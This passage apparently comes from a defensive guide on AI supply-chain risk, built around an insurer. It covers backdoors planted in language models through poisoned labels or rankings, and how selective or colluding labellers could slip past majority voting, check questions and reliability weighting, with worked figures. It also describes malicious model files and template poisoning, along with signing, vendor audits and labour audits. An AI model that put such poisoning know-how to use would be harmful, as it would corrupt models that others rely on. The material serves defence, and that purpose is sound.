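It is unclear whether this carries over to rankings. Rando and Tramèr found some evidence that it doesn't. When they trained the main model twice on data with 3% bad rankings, it saw more bad examples than a model trained once on data with 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. They concluded that the percentage mattered more than the number. Neither study ran the direct test, which would be to vary the amount of clean ranking data while holding the number of bad rankings fixed. The answer matters to a developer with a million rankings, because 5% would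 be 50,000 bad ones, far more than a few workers could produce, while one person might produce a few hundred in a few days.

Souly and colleagues list several other gaps. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that makes a model safe to release, and previous studies disagree. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one, such as approving invoices from one garage, might need more examples. Their largest model was small by current standards. They write that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, and that nobody has thoroughly studied how feasible it would be to infiltrate a contractor.

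There seems to be no public record of data workers successfully poisoning a model that a company then released. The closest case involves a contractor, also interviewed by Cox, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose. The contractor said, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes", and Cox's article gives no evidence of damage to any model. The lack of known cases is only modest reassurance, though, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to notice and a developer that found one might not announce it.

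Some people do want to corrupt models. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to hide faulty code in their pages for AI companies to collect. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. They chose the web rather than data work, perhaps because anyone can publish a page without an interview, identity check or review.

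### Asking several people

The simplest defence is to give each item to several workers and accept the majority's answer. Suppose 10% of workers are colluding, which means that they have agreed to give the same wrong answers, and everyone else is right. If the vendor assigns three workers to each item at random, the colluders have a majority when at least two of the three are theirs:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

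With five workers, they need at least three, and the figure falls to 0.86%. The developer pays three or five times as much for this protection.

This 2.8% is below the 5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's main model but well above the 0.5% that damaged their reward model. The comparison is rough, because their attacker also wrote the prompts. If a fixed number of bad examples is enough, however large the dataset, redundancy looks less adequate, because colluders would control about 860 answers out of 100,000 even with five workers per item.

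The calculation assumes that the vendor assigns work at random. On Outlier, tasks have gone to whoever clicked first. Colluders who can choose their tasks will avoid items where they would be outvoted. Suppose 10,000 items get three labels each, and colluders supply 3,000 of the 30,000 labels. If they put exactly two on each item they attack, they decide the labels of 1,500 items, or 15%.

| Share of labels from colluders | Three per item, random | Five per item, random | Three per item, colluders choose | Five per item, colluders choose |
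|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 15% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 30% | 33.3% |

When colluders choose their tasks, paying for five labels per item instead of three makes the result slightly worse, because they need only 60% of the labels for a majority (three of five) instead of 67% (two of three). They could also concentrate on one subject and control the majority on nearly every item about, say, a rare spinal injury. A vendor can prevent this by assigning tasks itself, but workers then lose some of the flexibility that attracts them to the job.

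One person holding several accounts is a different problem. A vendor will normally stop an account from labelling the same item twice, so a dishonest person with one account can't outvote two honest colleagues. But if that person holds 40 accounts on a project with 360 honest workers, and three accounts are drawn at random for each item, they would have a majority on about 2.7% of items. The calculation for colluders assumed that dozens of people would agree to cheat and keep quiet about it, which is much less likely than one person buying logins.

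### Check questions

A vendor can also mix in questions to which it already knows the answers, and remove workers who get too many wrong. Suppose a worker has to get at least eight out of ten yes-or-no questions right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways to guess, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them contain eight, nine or ten correct answers. Someone who guesses therefore passes with probability

56 / 1,024 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%

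Requiring eight correct answers out of ten is a reasonable filter for one person, since a guesser passes only about 5.5% of the time. But if someone guesses on 40 accounts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.945⁴⁰ ≈ 0.90. A longer test helps, because a guesser has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. An honest worker who is right 90% of the time will still fail the eight-out-of-ten test about 7% of the time, and may lose the job because of it.

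Chatbots can answer many check questions at least as well as people. Three current chatbots all correctly answered Xu and Malkin's multiple-choice question, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. The researchers guess that these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Check questions may therefore continue to catch lazy AI users until those users give the whole survey to an AI agent.

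Answers to open questions can also reveal AI use. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI answers named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other answers did, and those were more likely to name a relative or friend. This clue probably won't last, since a newer model may name different guests and a worker can ask it for a less predictable answer.

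A poisoner can pass a vendor's checks by labelling everything correctly except the target. If the wrong labels concern only one rare injury, the poisoner will look like an excellent worker on a test of common injuries. To catch the poisoner, the vendor would have to test for that rare injury without knowing that an attack is under way.

### Estimating each worker's reliability

Developers can use Dawid–Skene models to estimate each worker's reliability from the workers' labels, without an answer key, and then give reliable workers' answers more weight. A simple version for yes-or-no questions works as follows.

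1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate how often each worker agrees with those guesses.
3. Work out the most probable answer to each item again, giving reliable workers more influence.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

If a worker is right with probability p, the vote has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one worker is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first says that a letter describes a fracture, and the others say that it doesn't. The weights are 2.94 for a fracture and 0.41 + 0.41 = 0.82 against. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability of a fracture is

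(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.89

The model overrules the majority and is probably right to do so.

This method copes well with the crude saboteur Cox interviewed. Someone who chooses at random between two answers is right half the time and gets a weight of zero. When there are only two answers to rank, someone who always chooses the worse one is almost as useful as an honest annotator, because their negative weight makes the model learn the opposite of their choices.

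The selective poisoner is more dangerous. Suppose a worker has a 99% reliability score after months of careful labelling, and two honest colleagues have 90%. The poisoner's vote has a weight of 4.60, while the honest workers' votes have 2.20 each, or 4.40 together. When the poisoner deliberately mislabels the rare injury, the model outputs the false label, which a simple majority vote would have rejected.

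Dawid–Skene models also assume that workers make their mistakes independently. Colluders who agree with one another can look reliable, and if they supply most of the labels, the model may treat their answers as correct and the honest workers' answers as wrong. The labels alone can't rule this out, because reversing every true answer and changing every reliability p to 1 − p would explain them equally well. Only the assumption that workers are usually better than chance favours one version over the other. Workers who use the same chatbot can also distort the results unintentionally, because their identical mistakes look like agreement on the truth.

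Even a surgeon who correctly distinguishes the two spinal injuries would get a low score from the model for disagreeing with everyone who followed the faulty guidelines. The developer can reduce this risk by having trusted specialists answer some of the items and treating their answers as correct in the calculation, as long as those items include spinal injuries and the specialists aren't using the same guidelines.

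## How can an organisation map and test its AI dependencies?

The insurer can't check every label that shaped the model reading its claims. But it can find out which suppliers it depends on, and limit how much harm each of them could do. A sensible order of work is:

1. List every AI service in use, including AI inside other products.
2. Trace the suppliers behind each service.
3. Record what data each supplier holds and what its credentials open.
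4. Rank the suppliers by the damage they could do.
5. Test the services, starting with the most dangerous.
6. Limit what suppliers keep and what their keys can reach.
7. Rehearse the loss of a vendor.

### What published guidance covers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* in 2025. In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's NCSC-NZ, published joint guidance titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes it as a revised and expanded version of an earlier text. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) added a list of the facts suppliers should record about an AI system's components. All three documents are voluntary.

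| Subject | CoSAI | NCSC-NZ | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding AI | Search internal systems and vendors' services | Get full visibility of AI systems and their supply chains | List the system's components |
| Suppliers' suppliers | Map dependencies | Identify subcontractors | List outside services that receive data |
| Credentials | Give the least access needed, replace keys regularly | Give software the least access needed | Record access controls |
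| Model files | Check signatures, ban unsafe formats | Use safe formats, keep a register of approved versions | Record each model's version and hash |
| Loss of a supplier | Prepare continuity plans and fallbacks | Put continuity terms in contracts | Record uptime |

CoSAI goes into more technical detail, especially about keys. It also acknowledges that customers of a fully managed service may have no contractual right to see much of the infrastructure. NCSC-NZ offers more guidance for buyers but leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. Neither explains how to rank suppliers or test a continuity plan.

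### Finding the services

The insurer already knows about its claims application. A search of its other contracts might turn up a fraud detector, a service that transcribes phone calls and a recruitment tool. The insurer should also check products it bought before they contained any AI, because a vendor can add an AI feature in a routine update without a new contract.

Staff may be using tools that nobody approved. A claims handler might paste a hospital letter into a personal chatbot account to translate it, and leave it out of a survey for fear of punishment. The insurer can learn more from expense claims, network records of connections to AI companies, and the list of outside applications that staff have linked to their work accounts. (Intruders reached Vercel through such a link.) Promising not to punish people who come forward, and offering them an approved tool that does the same job,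 should also help.

Comparing two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose a staff survey finds 18 tools and the network records reveal 24, with 12 tools in both. The insurer has found 18 + 24 − 12 = 30 different tools. The survey caught 12 of the 24 tools in the network records, or half. If it also caught half of all the tools in use, the total is

(18 × 24) / 12 = 36

so about six are still missing. Ecologists count animals in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but both would tend to miss a chatbot on someone's own phone. The real number is therefore probably higher.

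### Following a claim through the suppliers

For each service, the insurer asks who receives a claim and who they pass it to. It repeats the question for every company named in the answer. If nobody knows the answer, it should write "unknown" instead of leaving a blank, so the gap stays visible.

A general questionnaire often goes to the vendor's sales staff, who may answer in good faith without asking an engineer. A salesperson asked "Do you keep customer data?" might say no because the company doesn't train on it, even though its error logs keep full claims for 30 days. A more specific question is harder to get wrong by accident: "We sent a claim at ten o'clock yesterday. Which logs, caches and backups contain it now, and when will each copy disappear?" The insurer can also ask for the name of the engineer who answered and for evidence, such as the retention setting.

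The map should include every permitted route. If the gateway can send a claim to three inference providers, and each rents machines from two cloud companies, there are six possible routes. The insurer might see only one of them in a test. It can investigate all six or ask the software firm to switch some off. Switching routes off makes the map simpler but leaves fewer alternatives in an outage.

### What a bill of materials contains

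An organisation can answer some of these questions with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. These lists were originally meant to track ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a software library, a customer with good lists can search them to see which of its products contain that library.

The lists can be long, and nobody at the software firm is likely to know every dependency on them. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, Hugging Face's popular library for running models. Requests, a common library for connecting to websites, had 14.

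Two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both can describe models and datasets as well as code. A standard format lets one program read lists from many suppliers, but the suppliers still have to decide what to include. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's minimum for AI has seven groups of facts, here with invented entries for the claims service:

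| Group | Main contents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, version, date, signature | Software firm, version 4, 2 November 2026 |
| Whole system | Components, flows of data, outside services, use of customers' data | Claims go to a gateway; photographs go to an image service |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, parent model, training methods | Open-weight model, fine-tuned on old claims |
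| Datasets | Origin, sensitivity, labelling steps, licence | 5,000 hospital letters, labelled through a data vendor |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software, link to a list of hardware | Library that runs the model |
| Security | Controls, certificates, known vulnerabilities | Encryption of stored claims |
| Performance | Uptime, resistance to manipulation | Available 99.9% of the time |

These facts add to those in a list for ordinary software. CISA published its guidance on such lists, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026.

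An author who doesn't have a fact should mark it "unknown", which will happen often with rented models. The software firm needs a model's files to calculate its hash, and the developer of a closed model doesn't hand them over. So the insurer may get a closed model's name and version number but have no independent way to check that they match the model that is running.

The list also describes a system's components without showing how they got there. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX proves which registry or download site supplied a component. Cursor's users would have needed that information to spot the marketplace's malicious extensions.

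A bill of materials doesn't show which keys a supplier holds or how many claims are in its logs, so the insurer still needs its own map. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including how much a system can do without human approval, but left this out for now. The insurer should add it to the map, because an error in a payment the system makes by itself matters more than one in a summary that a person checks. The group also warns that a bill of materials doesn't improve security until it is connected to other tools, such as software that searches for known vulnerabilities.

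Finally, lists go out of date. If the insurer has 20 AI suppliers, and each changes a model or subcontractor twice a year, that makes 40 changes a year, or about one every nine days. A list reviewed only once a year would nearly always be out of date. It is better for suppliers to send a new version whenever a component changes, and for the insurer's software to highlight the differences.

### Recording and ranking what could go wrong

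Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and keeps three years of them in its database, which makes 2,000 × 365 × 3 = 2,190,000 records. Its map might look like this:

| Supplier | What it holds | What its credentials open | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Claims in progress | The whole claims database | Theft or alteration of 2.19 million records |
| Gateway | Recent claims in its logs | Accounts at three inference providers | Theft of claims, false answers and loss of service |
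| Inference provider | Claims from the past 30 days | Nothing at the insurer | Theft of 60,000 claims, or false summaries |
| Cloud company | The machines that store or process the claims | Other suppliers' systems | Loss of several services at once |
| Data vendor | A sample of hospital letters | The developer's labelling tools | Theft of letters, or corrupted labels |
| Developer of an open-weight model | No claims | Nothing at the insurer | A hidden fault in every copy of the model |

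The insurer can score each supplier from 1 to 5 on three points: how many people's records a thief could take, how much money could move because of a false result before anyone noticed, and how soon losing the service would cause serious harm. It should then rank suppliers by their highest score, because an average would put a supplier with scores of 1, 1 and 5 below one that scored 3 on everything, even though only the first could cause a disaster.

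It makes sense for the insurer to rank suppliers first by the consequences of an attack, which it can work out from its own map, and to use the likelihood of an attack only to choose between suppliers with similar scores. Contract price is a poor basis for ranking, because a gateway that costs a few hundred euros a month might hold keys to every model the insurer uses. Past breaches are not much better, because a supplier that has never reported one may be secure or may have failed to notice.

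### Malicious model files

An insurer that wants an open-weight model as a backup usually downloads it from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where some model files contain malware.

The danger of loading a model file depends partly on its format. Pickle, a format for saving Python objects, can store instructions for rebuilding a model, which the computer follows when it loads the file. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* explains that an attacker can add instructions that steal data or take control of the machine. The model may still read hospital letters accurately, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack.

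*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 investigation that found over a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face. In 2023, other researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, which could have let attackers upload malicious models under other people's names. The joint guidance published by NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research that found people were still uploading malicious model files that security checks failed to flag. These figures cover only what researchers happened to find, so they don't show how common such files are.

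Safer formats, such as safetensors, store the weights without executable code. NCSC-NZ recommends them and sees few disadvantages. The insurer could refuse pickle files and first open any downloaded model on an isolated machine with no credentials on it. However, a safe format won't protect the insurer from a backdoor in the weights, because the file still has to include them.

### What a signature proves

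A digital signature lets the insurer check that the files it downloaded are the ones the publisher released. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, to work with models:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of the model's files. Changing even one weight would change the hash.
2. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary signing key. The certificate may last only ten minutes, so the publisher has no long-term key to guard.
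3. The publisher signs the hash, and Sigstore adds a record to a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
4. The insurer's computer recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature, the publisher's identity and the log.

Hashing and signing a model takes little time. On a powerful machine, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 32 minutes for the largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, whose files totalled nearly 2,300 gigabytes. Hashing took almost all of that time. A small model took under two seconds.

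Publishers have been slow to sign their models. An older scheme on Hugging Face, which required them to manage their own keys, covered fewer than 2% of models. Nvidia now signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signatures at download must still be done manually. Organisations that skip this check get no protection from the signatures.

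A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' words, it gives "no information about what a model actually does". If a saboteur poisoned the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and the signature would still be valid. An attacker can also sign malware under their own name. The insurer therefore has to decide beforehand whose signature it expects, and watch for names that closely resemble a well-known developer's.

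The identity check also has a weakness. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a repository could itself confirm publishers' identities, which would make signing almost effortless. But someone who took over a publisher's account at the repository might then be able to sign as that publisher. If somebody was monitoring the public log, the real publisher would have a chance to notice.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes using signatures for other claims as well, such as a model's score on a test. The customer would know who made the claim and that nobody had changed it, but would still have to decide whether to believe it. CoSAI also recommends checking signatures straight after download and again just before loading, in case someone alters the files in between.

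### Files that the signature doesn't cover

A model comes with templates and settings as well as weights. A template is text that a program wraps around each request, so changing it can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files. The attack works because publishers commonly sign only part of a release. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use would prevent the attack.

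Compressed models are harder to verify. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, with rounded weights, made by someone other than the developer. Rounding changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature only shows who they are, not whether they compressed the original faithfully or added a backdoor.

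An organisation can check a compressed model independently by repeating the compression and seeing whether the result is identical. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offered models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed copies. Two contained no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. Although 148 gave access to the necessary source files, all 198 lacked a full description of the software environment, which can slightly change how the computer rounds a number.

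The zero comes from poor records and doesn't mean the copies can't be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any file in the most common four-bit format. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for rounding each part, seven of the eight came out identical on ordinary PC processors. They also found a setting that produced the same file on every machine they tested, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem with little effort.

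Until they do, the insurer can download the developer's signed original and compress it itself. This takes some computing time and a much larger download, but the insurer then knows where its copy came from.

### Testing the service

The insurer rents its main model, so it has no files to check and has to test the service from outside. The thousand old claims it used in January make a good regular test. It should rerun them every month and after every announced change, sending them by the same route as real claims. The software firm's instructions, the gateway and the model all affect the result, so testing the model alone could miss a fault. There are separate statistical tests for whether the vendor is serving the promised model.

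The insurer should keep the correct answers in-house. If they reached a vendor that trains on customers' data, a later model might do well on these claims only because it had been trained on the answers. NCSC-NZ also warns that a comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. It recommends a register of tested and approved model versions, which would let the insurer see when a new version had not been tested.

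The test set should also include deliberate attacks, such as the invoice with a hidden sentence.

The insurer can test for leaks by planting invented claims, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would show that somebody had copied the claim and used it. But silence is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose 20 of the 60,000 claims at the inference provider are invented, and a thief takes a random 1% of the total. The chance that the thief gets at least one of them is only

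1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

and even then the insurer learns nothing unless the thief writes to the address.

### Keeping less data with the vendor

An inference provider that receives 2,000 claims a day and keeps each one for 30 days holds 60,000 records at any time. If it keeps each claim for only one day, it holds 2,000, so an intruder who copies everything in a single visit gets 97% less.

Short retention helps less if the intruder stays. Over ten days, another 20,000 claims pass through the provider, so the intruder could take 80,000 records with 30-day retention or 22,000 with one-day retention. The shorter period still prevents most of the loss, but the ratio between the two totals has fallen from 30 to less than four. Short retention works best when the vendor also detects intruders quickly.

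The insurer has to set the limit for every supplier that stores the claim. If the inference provider deletes claims after a day but the gateway keeps full logs for 30 days, a thief can still find 60,000 records at the gateway. Backups, error reports and samples for human review may have their own time limits.

If the vendor deletes requests early, it can't investigate when a policyholder complains two weeks later that a summary was wrong. The insurer can solve this by keeping its own copy of each request and answer, next to the claim it already stores. It can also send the vendor less data. The model doesn't need a policyholder's name or bank details to find the date of an injury, so the application could remove them and put them back afterwards.

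### Narrowing one key

The software firm's key opens the whole claims database, although the application only works on recent claims. CoSAI recommends giving each component no more access than it needs, reviewing permissions regularly and granting some of them only for as long as a job lasts. Here is how far a thief with the firm's key could get under different restrictions:

| What the key allows | Records a thief could read |
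|---|---|
| Reading and writing everything | 2,190,000 |
| Reading and writing claims from the past 7 days | 14,000 |
| The same, but at most 500 claims an hour, with the theft discovered after 6 hours | 3,000 |
| Adding summaries, without reading anything | 0 |

Limiting the key to a week of claims reduces the possible theft by more than 99%. The change would probably take an engineer a day or two, and nobody using the application would notice it. A limit of 500 claims an hour is enough for normal work, since 2,000 claims over an eight-hour day come to 250 an hour, and it would slow a mass theft enough for someone to spot it.

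A thief with a key that can only add summaries couldn't use it to read claims, but could still add false summaries. The insurer could hold new summaries in a separate area until its own software has checked them, for example by comparing the sum with the invoice. It can also make the key work only from the software firm's network, though this wouldn't stop an intruder already inside that network.

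Limiting a supplier's permissions doesn't help if the records it can still read contain other keys, as Cursor's did. The insurer should search its stored documents and chat logs for passwords before any supplier can read them.

### Rehearsing the loss of a vendor

A plan for replacing a vendor often contains mistakes that nobody notices until they try it. The person who can cancel a key may be on holiday, or the replacement may reject photographs above a certain size. The insurer can find these problems in a rehearsal, using a copy of its claims system so that no policyholder is affected:

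1. Choose a vendor near the top of the ranking and a reason for losing it, such as a break-in at the inference provider. Tell only the people running the exercise in advance.
2. Announce the loss and start the clock.
3. Cancel every credential that the vendor holds or could have seen, then try the old ones to confirm that they fail.
4. Switch to the replacement, or to processing claims by hand.
5. Run the thousand old claims through the replacement and compare the errors with those of the usual service.
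6. Ask the old vendor for a list of the data it still holds and a date for deleting it.
7. Switch back, and give each problem an owner and a deadline.

The insurer can't do all this unless its suppliers take part too. It can cancel the database key it gave the software firm, but only the software firm can cancel the gateway's access, and the gateway's operator may have to replace its own keys to the inference providers. If a supplier refuses to take part, the insurer learns to expect little help from it in a real emergency.

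Suppose the exercise gives these results:

| Measure | How to time or count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to revoke access | From the announcement until the last old credential fails | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Time to restore service | From the announcement until the replacement handles claims at normal volume | 2 days |
| Loss of accuracy | Wrong amounts in the same 1,000 old claims | 12 before, 31 after |

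An intruder could have kept using the old keys for more than three hours. If the insurer spent two of those hours finding the only person with permission to cancel the keys, it can shorten the delay by giving a second person that permission.

If an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day, a two-day interruption leaves 4,000 waiting. A replacement service that can process 2,500 a day would reduce the backlog by 500 a day and clear it in eight days. Restoring the service in half a day would leave 1,000 claims waiting, which would take two days to clear. The insurer should therefore measure the replacement's capacity as well as how fast it can switch.

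The replacement made 19 more errors per thousand claims, which would mean about 38 more wrong amounts a day. A test of this size is imprecise, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 63 a day. Still, the insurer now knows it would need extra people to check amounts during a switch and can arrange for them in advance.

If switching to the backup vendor causes no loss of accuracy, the insurer should check whether both vendors run the same model. They may well do so if the backup makes the same 12 errors on the same 12 claims, although unrelated models can also misread the same illegible letters. The insurer should ask both vendors which model they use. If they use the same one, the insurer still needs a different model in case someone discovers a backdoor in the shared model or its developer withdraws it, and it needs to rehearse that switch separately.

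## How can the labour behind a model be audited?

The insurer's tests cannot show whether the people who labelled hospital letters had time to read them, or whether former data workers can still log in, so somebody has to examine the work itself. The developer that bought the labels can require its data vendor by contract to provide records. The insurer has no contract with either company, so it can only ask for records, usually through several other companies.

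### What each auditor can get

A large developer has power over its vendors. Silva (2026), in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, reports that a single client sometimes provides between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor that depends this much on one client will probably answer a detailed question if the client insists. If the work happens in the developer's own labelling tools, the developer already has the login times and the finished labels. It is less likely to know what a staffing firm pays its workers or who did the work.

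A client's power to drop a vendor also gives workers a reason to keep quiet. In 2024 Google ended its contract with the data vendor Appen, which had earned about 30% of its revenue from Google, saying it wanted to be more efficient. A year earlier, workers on the contract had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Whatever the reason, workers who have seen a client leave may tell the next client's auditor that everything is fine.

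The insurer can expect much less. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they had used for their models. Silva used public sources to list at least 30 vendors that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. The insurer could use this list to decide which companies to ask about, but not to find out who labelled the hospital letters. When SOMO, which published the research, contacted Amazon, the company cited its general standards for all suppliers.

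The insurer can probably get a written answer about whether people read its own claims, and perhaps a summary of an outside assessment that gives its date and the sites it covered. It is unlikely to get pay records or speak to workers. If the model has open weights, the developer may have no duty to reply.

### Seven questions for a data vendor

A developer should ask for records that it can compare with something it already has.

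| Question | Evidence from the vendor | The developer's own check |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the subcontractors? | Every firm on the project, with countries and numbers of workers | Do workers log in from those countries? |
| How do you check identity? | Checks at sign-up and later, with the number of accounts blocked | Do several accounts share a device? |
| What can workers see? | A demonstration from an ordinary worker's account | Can that account open another project's files? |
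| How quickly does access end? | Departure and closure times for everyone who left last quarter | Did anyone log in after leaving? |
| How do you set pay? | Timed trials, and payslips for workers the developer chooses | How many hours did those workers log? |
| How do workers report faults? | Number of reports, response times and resulting changes | Does anyone report a planted error? |
| How do you sample labels? | The sampling rule, the error rates and who does the checking | Do specialists agree with labels chosen at random? |

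If the developer asks how quickly access ends, an answer such as "We take security very seriously and remove access promptly, in line with best practice" is empty, because nothing in it could turn out to be false.

A good answer might be: "412 people left between July and September. We closed 405 of their accounts within an hour. Seven stayed open for up to three days because a staffing firm told us late. The attached list shows when each person left and when we closed their account." The developer can compare the list with its own login records. It also knows that the staffing firm needs to report departures sooner.

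If the developer can't check every account, it should choose the sample itself, because a sample picked by the vendor would be very weak evidence, whatever its size. If 5% of former workers' accounts are still open, a random sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

To test the reporting channel, the developer could put a harmless contradiction into a guideline and see how long workers take to report it. If nobody reports it, that would suggest that workers aren't reading the guideline or don't think problems are worth reporting. The developer should pay workers for the extra time and leave the affected tasks out of their quality scores.

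Security checks often omit these labour questions. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data vendors to other companies. According to Silva, Amazon checks those vendors' cybersecurity and technology controls and whether their employees sign secrecy agreements, but there is no sign that it looks at working conditions. A small developer that relies on this screening would still have to ask about pay and fault reporting.

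### Partnership on AI's questions

Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together AI companies, academics and campaign groups, uses the term "data enrichment" for labelling and related work. In its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022), it asks developers to pay at least a living wage, enough for a basic but decent life where the worker lives. *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources to Improve Conditions* lists four more rules: run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, give them verified instructions, and set up regular communication. Google's DeepMind helped develop these resources and has used them.

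Partnership on AI published two sets of questions in 2024. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* is for discussions with vendors, and its *Transparency Template* is for a developer's own teams. Both include questions about whether pay rates allow for time that often goes unpaid, such as reading instructions.

However, the organisation did not specify what a good answer would contain or what evidence should support it. Partnership on AI's *Public Comment* explains that working arrangements vary widely and that it was wary of setting "an arbitrary ceiling". This concern is reasonable, but without a standard, the developer decides whether an empty answer is acceptable. The questions help prepare an audit, but the developer still has to gather the evidence.

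### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each area is worth up to two points, and a company can get the second only if it has earned the first. Researchers read company documents, question managers and interview workers in confidence. Outside reviewers score the evidence independently, and the company can then submit more evidence before Fairwork settles the final score. A missing point means Fairwork could not confirm that the company met the standard, so it doesn't prove a violation.

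Fairwork (2025) gave Appen's site in Cavite, in the Philippines, four points out of ten. Appen earned one for paying the minimum wage, two for management and one for giving workers a collective voice, but none for conditions or contracts. The researchers visited the site, received 129 valid survey responses from among about 1,400 data workers, and interviewed 14 people. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment.

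One interview shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on activity logs alone. On some projects, software counted workers as idle after two minutes of inactivity. A worker whom Fairwork calls Marites said she asked colleagues to click her mouse so she could go to the toilet. The log would have shown her working while she was away and credited her with whatever a colleague clicked, so strict monitoring made the record of who did the work less reliable.

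Appen got full marks for management, which includes letting workers raise concerns safely, but another worker interviewed had seen people "let go after they complained". A developer that read only the score would miss this. The rating also covers only one site, with 1,400 data workers. Appen claims a worldwide workforce of more than a million, mostly remote freelancers, so the site would account for about 0.14% of it.

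Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) examined a much smaller vendor, Tinkogroup, which is based in Estonia and has about 55 contractors, mainly in Ukraine. Tinkogroup forwarded the survey invitation to its workers, 23 of whom replied, and eight of those gave interviews. They earned about $387 a month on average, more than the minimum wage but less than estimates of a living wage. New workers signed a secrecy agreement but had no written contract for their first two months.

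Tinkogroup made 15 changes, mostly to policies and contracts. Fairwork warns that the effect of the new policies will depend on whether the company applies them. Fairwork did not publish Tinkogroup's score, although it argues in the same report that public scores create accountability.

Silva found that Fairwork had assessed only four of the 30 vendors on SOMO's list, and all four scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Scale AI told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas". Assessing whether a manager treats people fairly is partly subjective, but a developer with payslips and records of working hours can check the findings on pay for itself.

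Fairwork also offers certificates to companies that buy data work. A company earns the "Onboard" certificate while Fairwork is still looking for risks in its supply chain, and the "Endorsed" certificate only after follow-up audits confirm lasting improvements. If the insurer sees Fairwork's name on a developer's website, it should check which certificate the developer holds.

### What workers publish themselves

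Workers can also collect evidence without an employer's permission. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the companies and researchers who post tasks, called requesters, can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which determines what other tasks they can take. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created Turkopticon so that workers could review requesters and see one another's reviews while choosing tasks. *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) reports 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters since early 2009.

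In *Turkopticon*, Irani (2025) reports that the project's reviews warned workers about bad requesters, but that in ten years Amazon did nothing about the causes of the problems they described. Workers have led the project since 2019 and have campaigned against mass rejections, but have not yet got what they asked for. In 2022, a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its tasks, which paid a penny each. Amazon acknowledged six months later that the rejections were wrong, but refused to compensate the workers.

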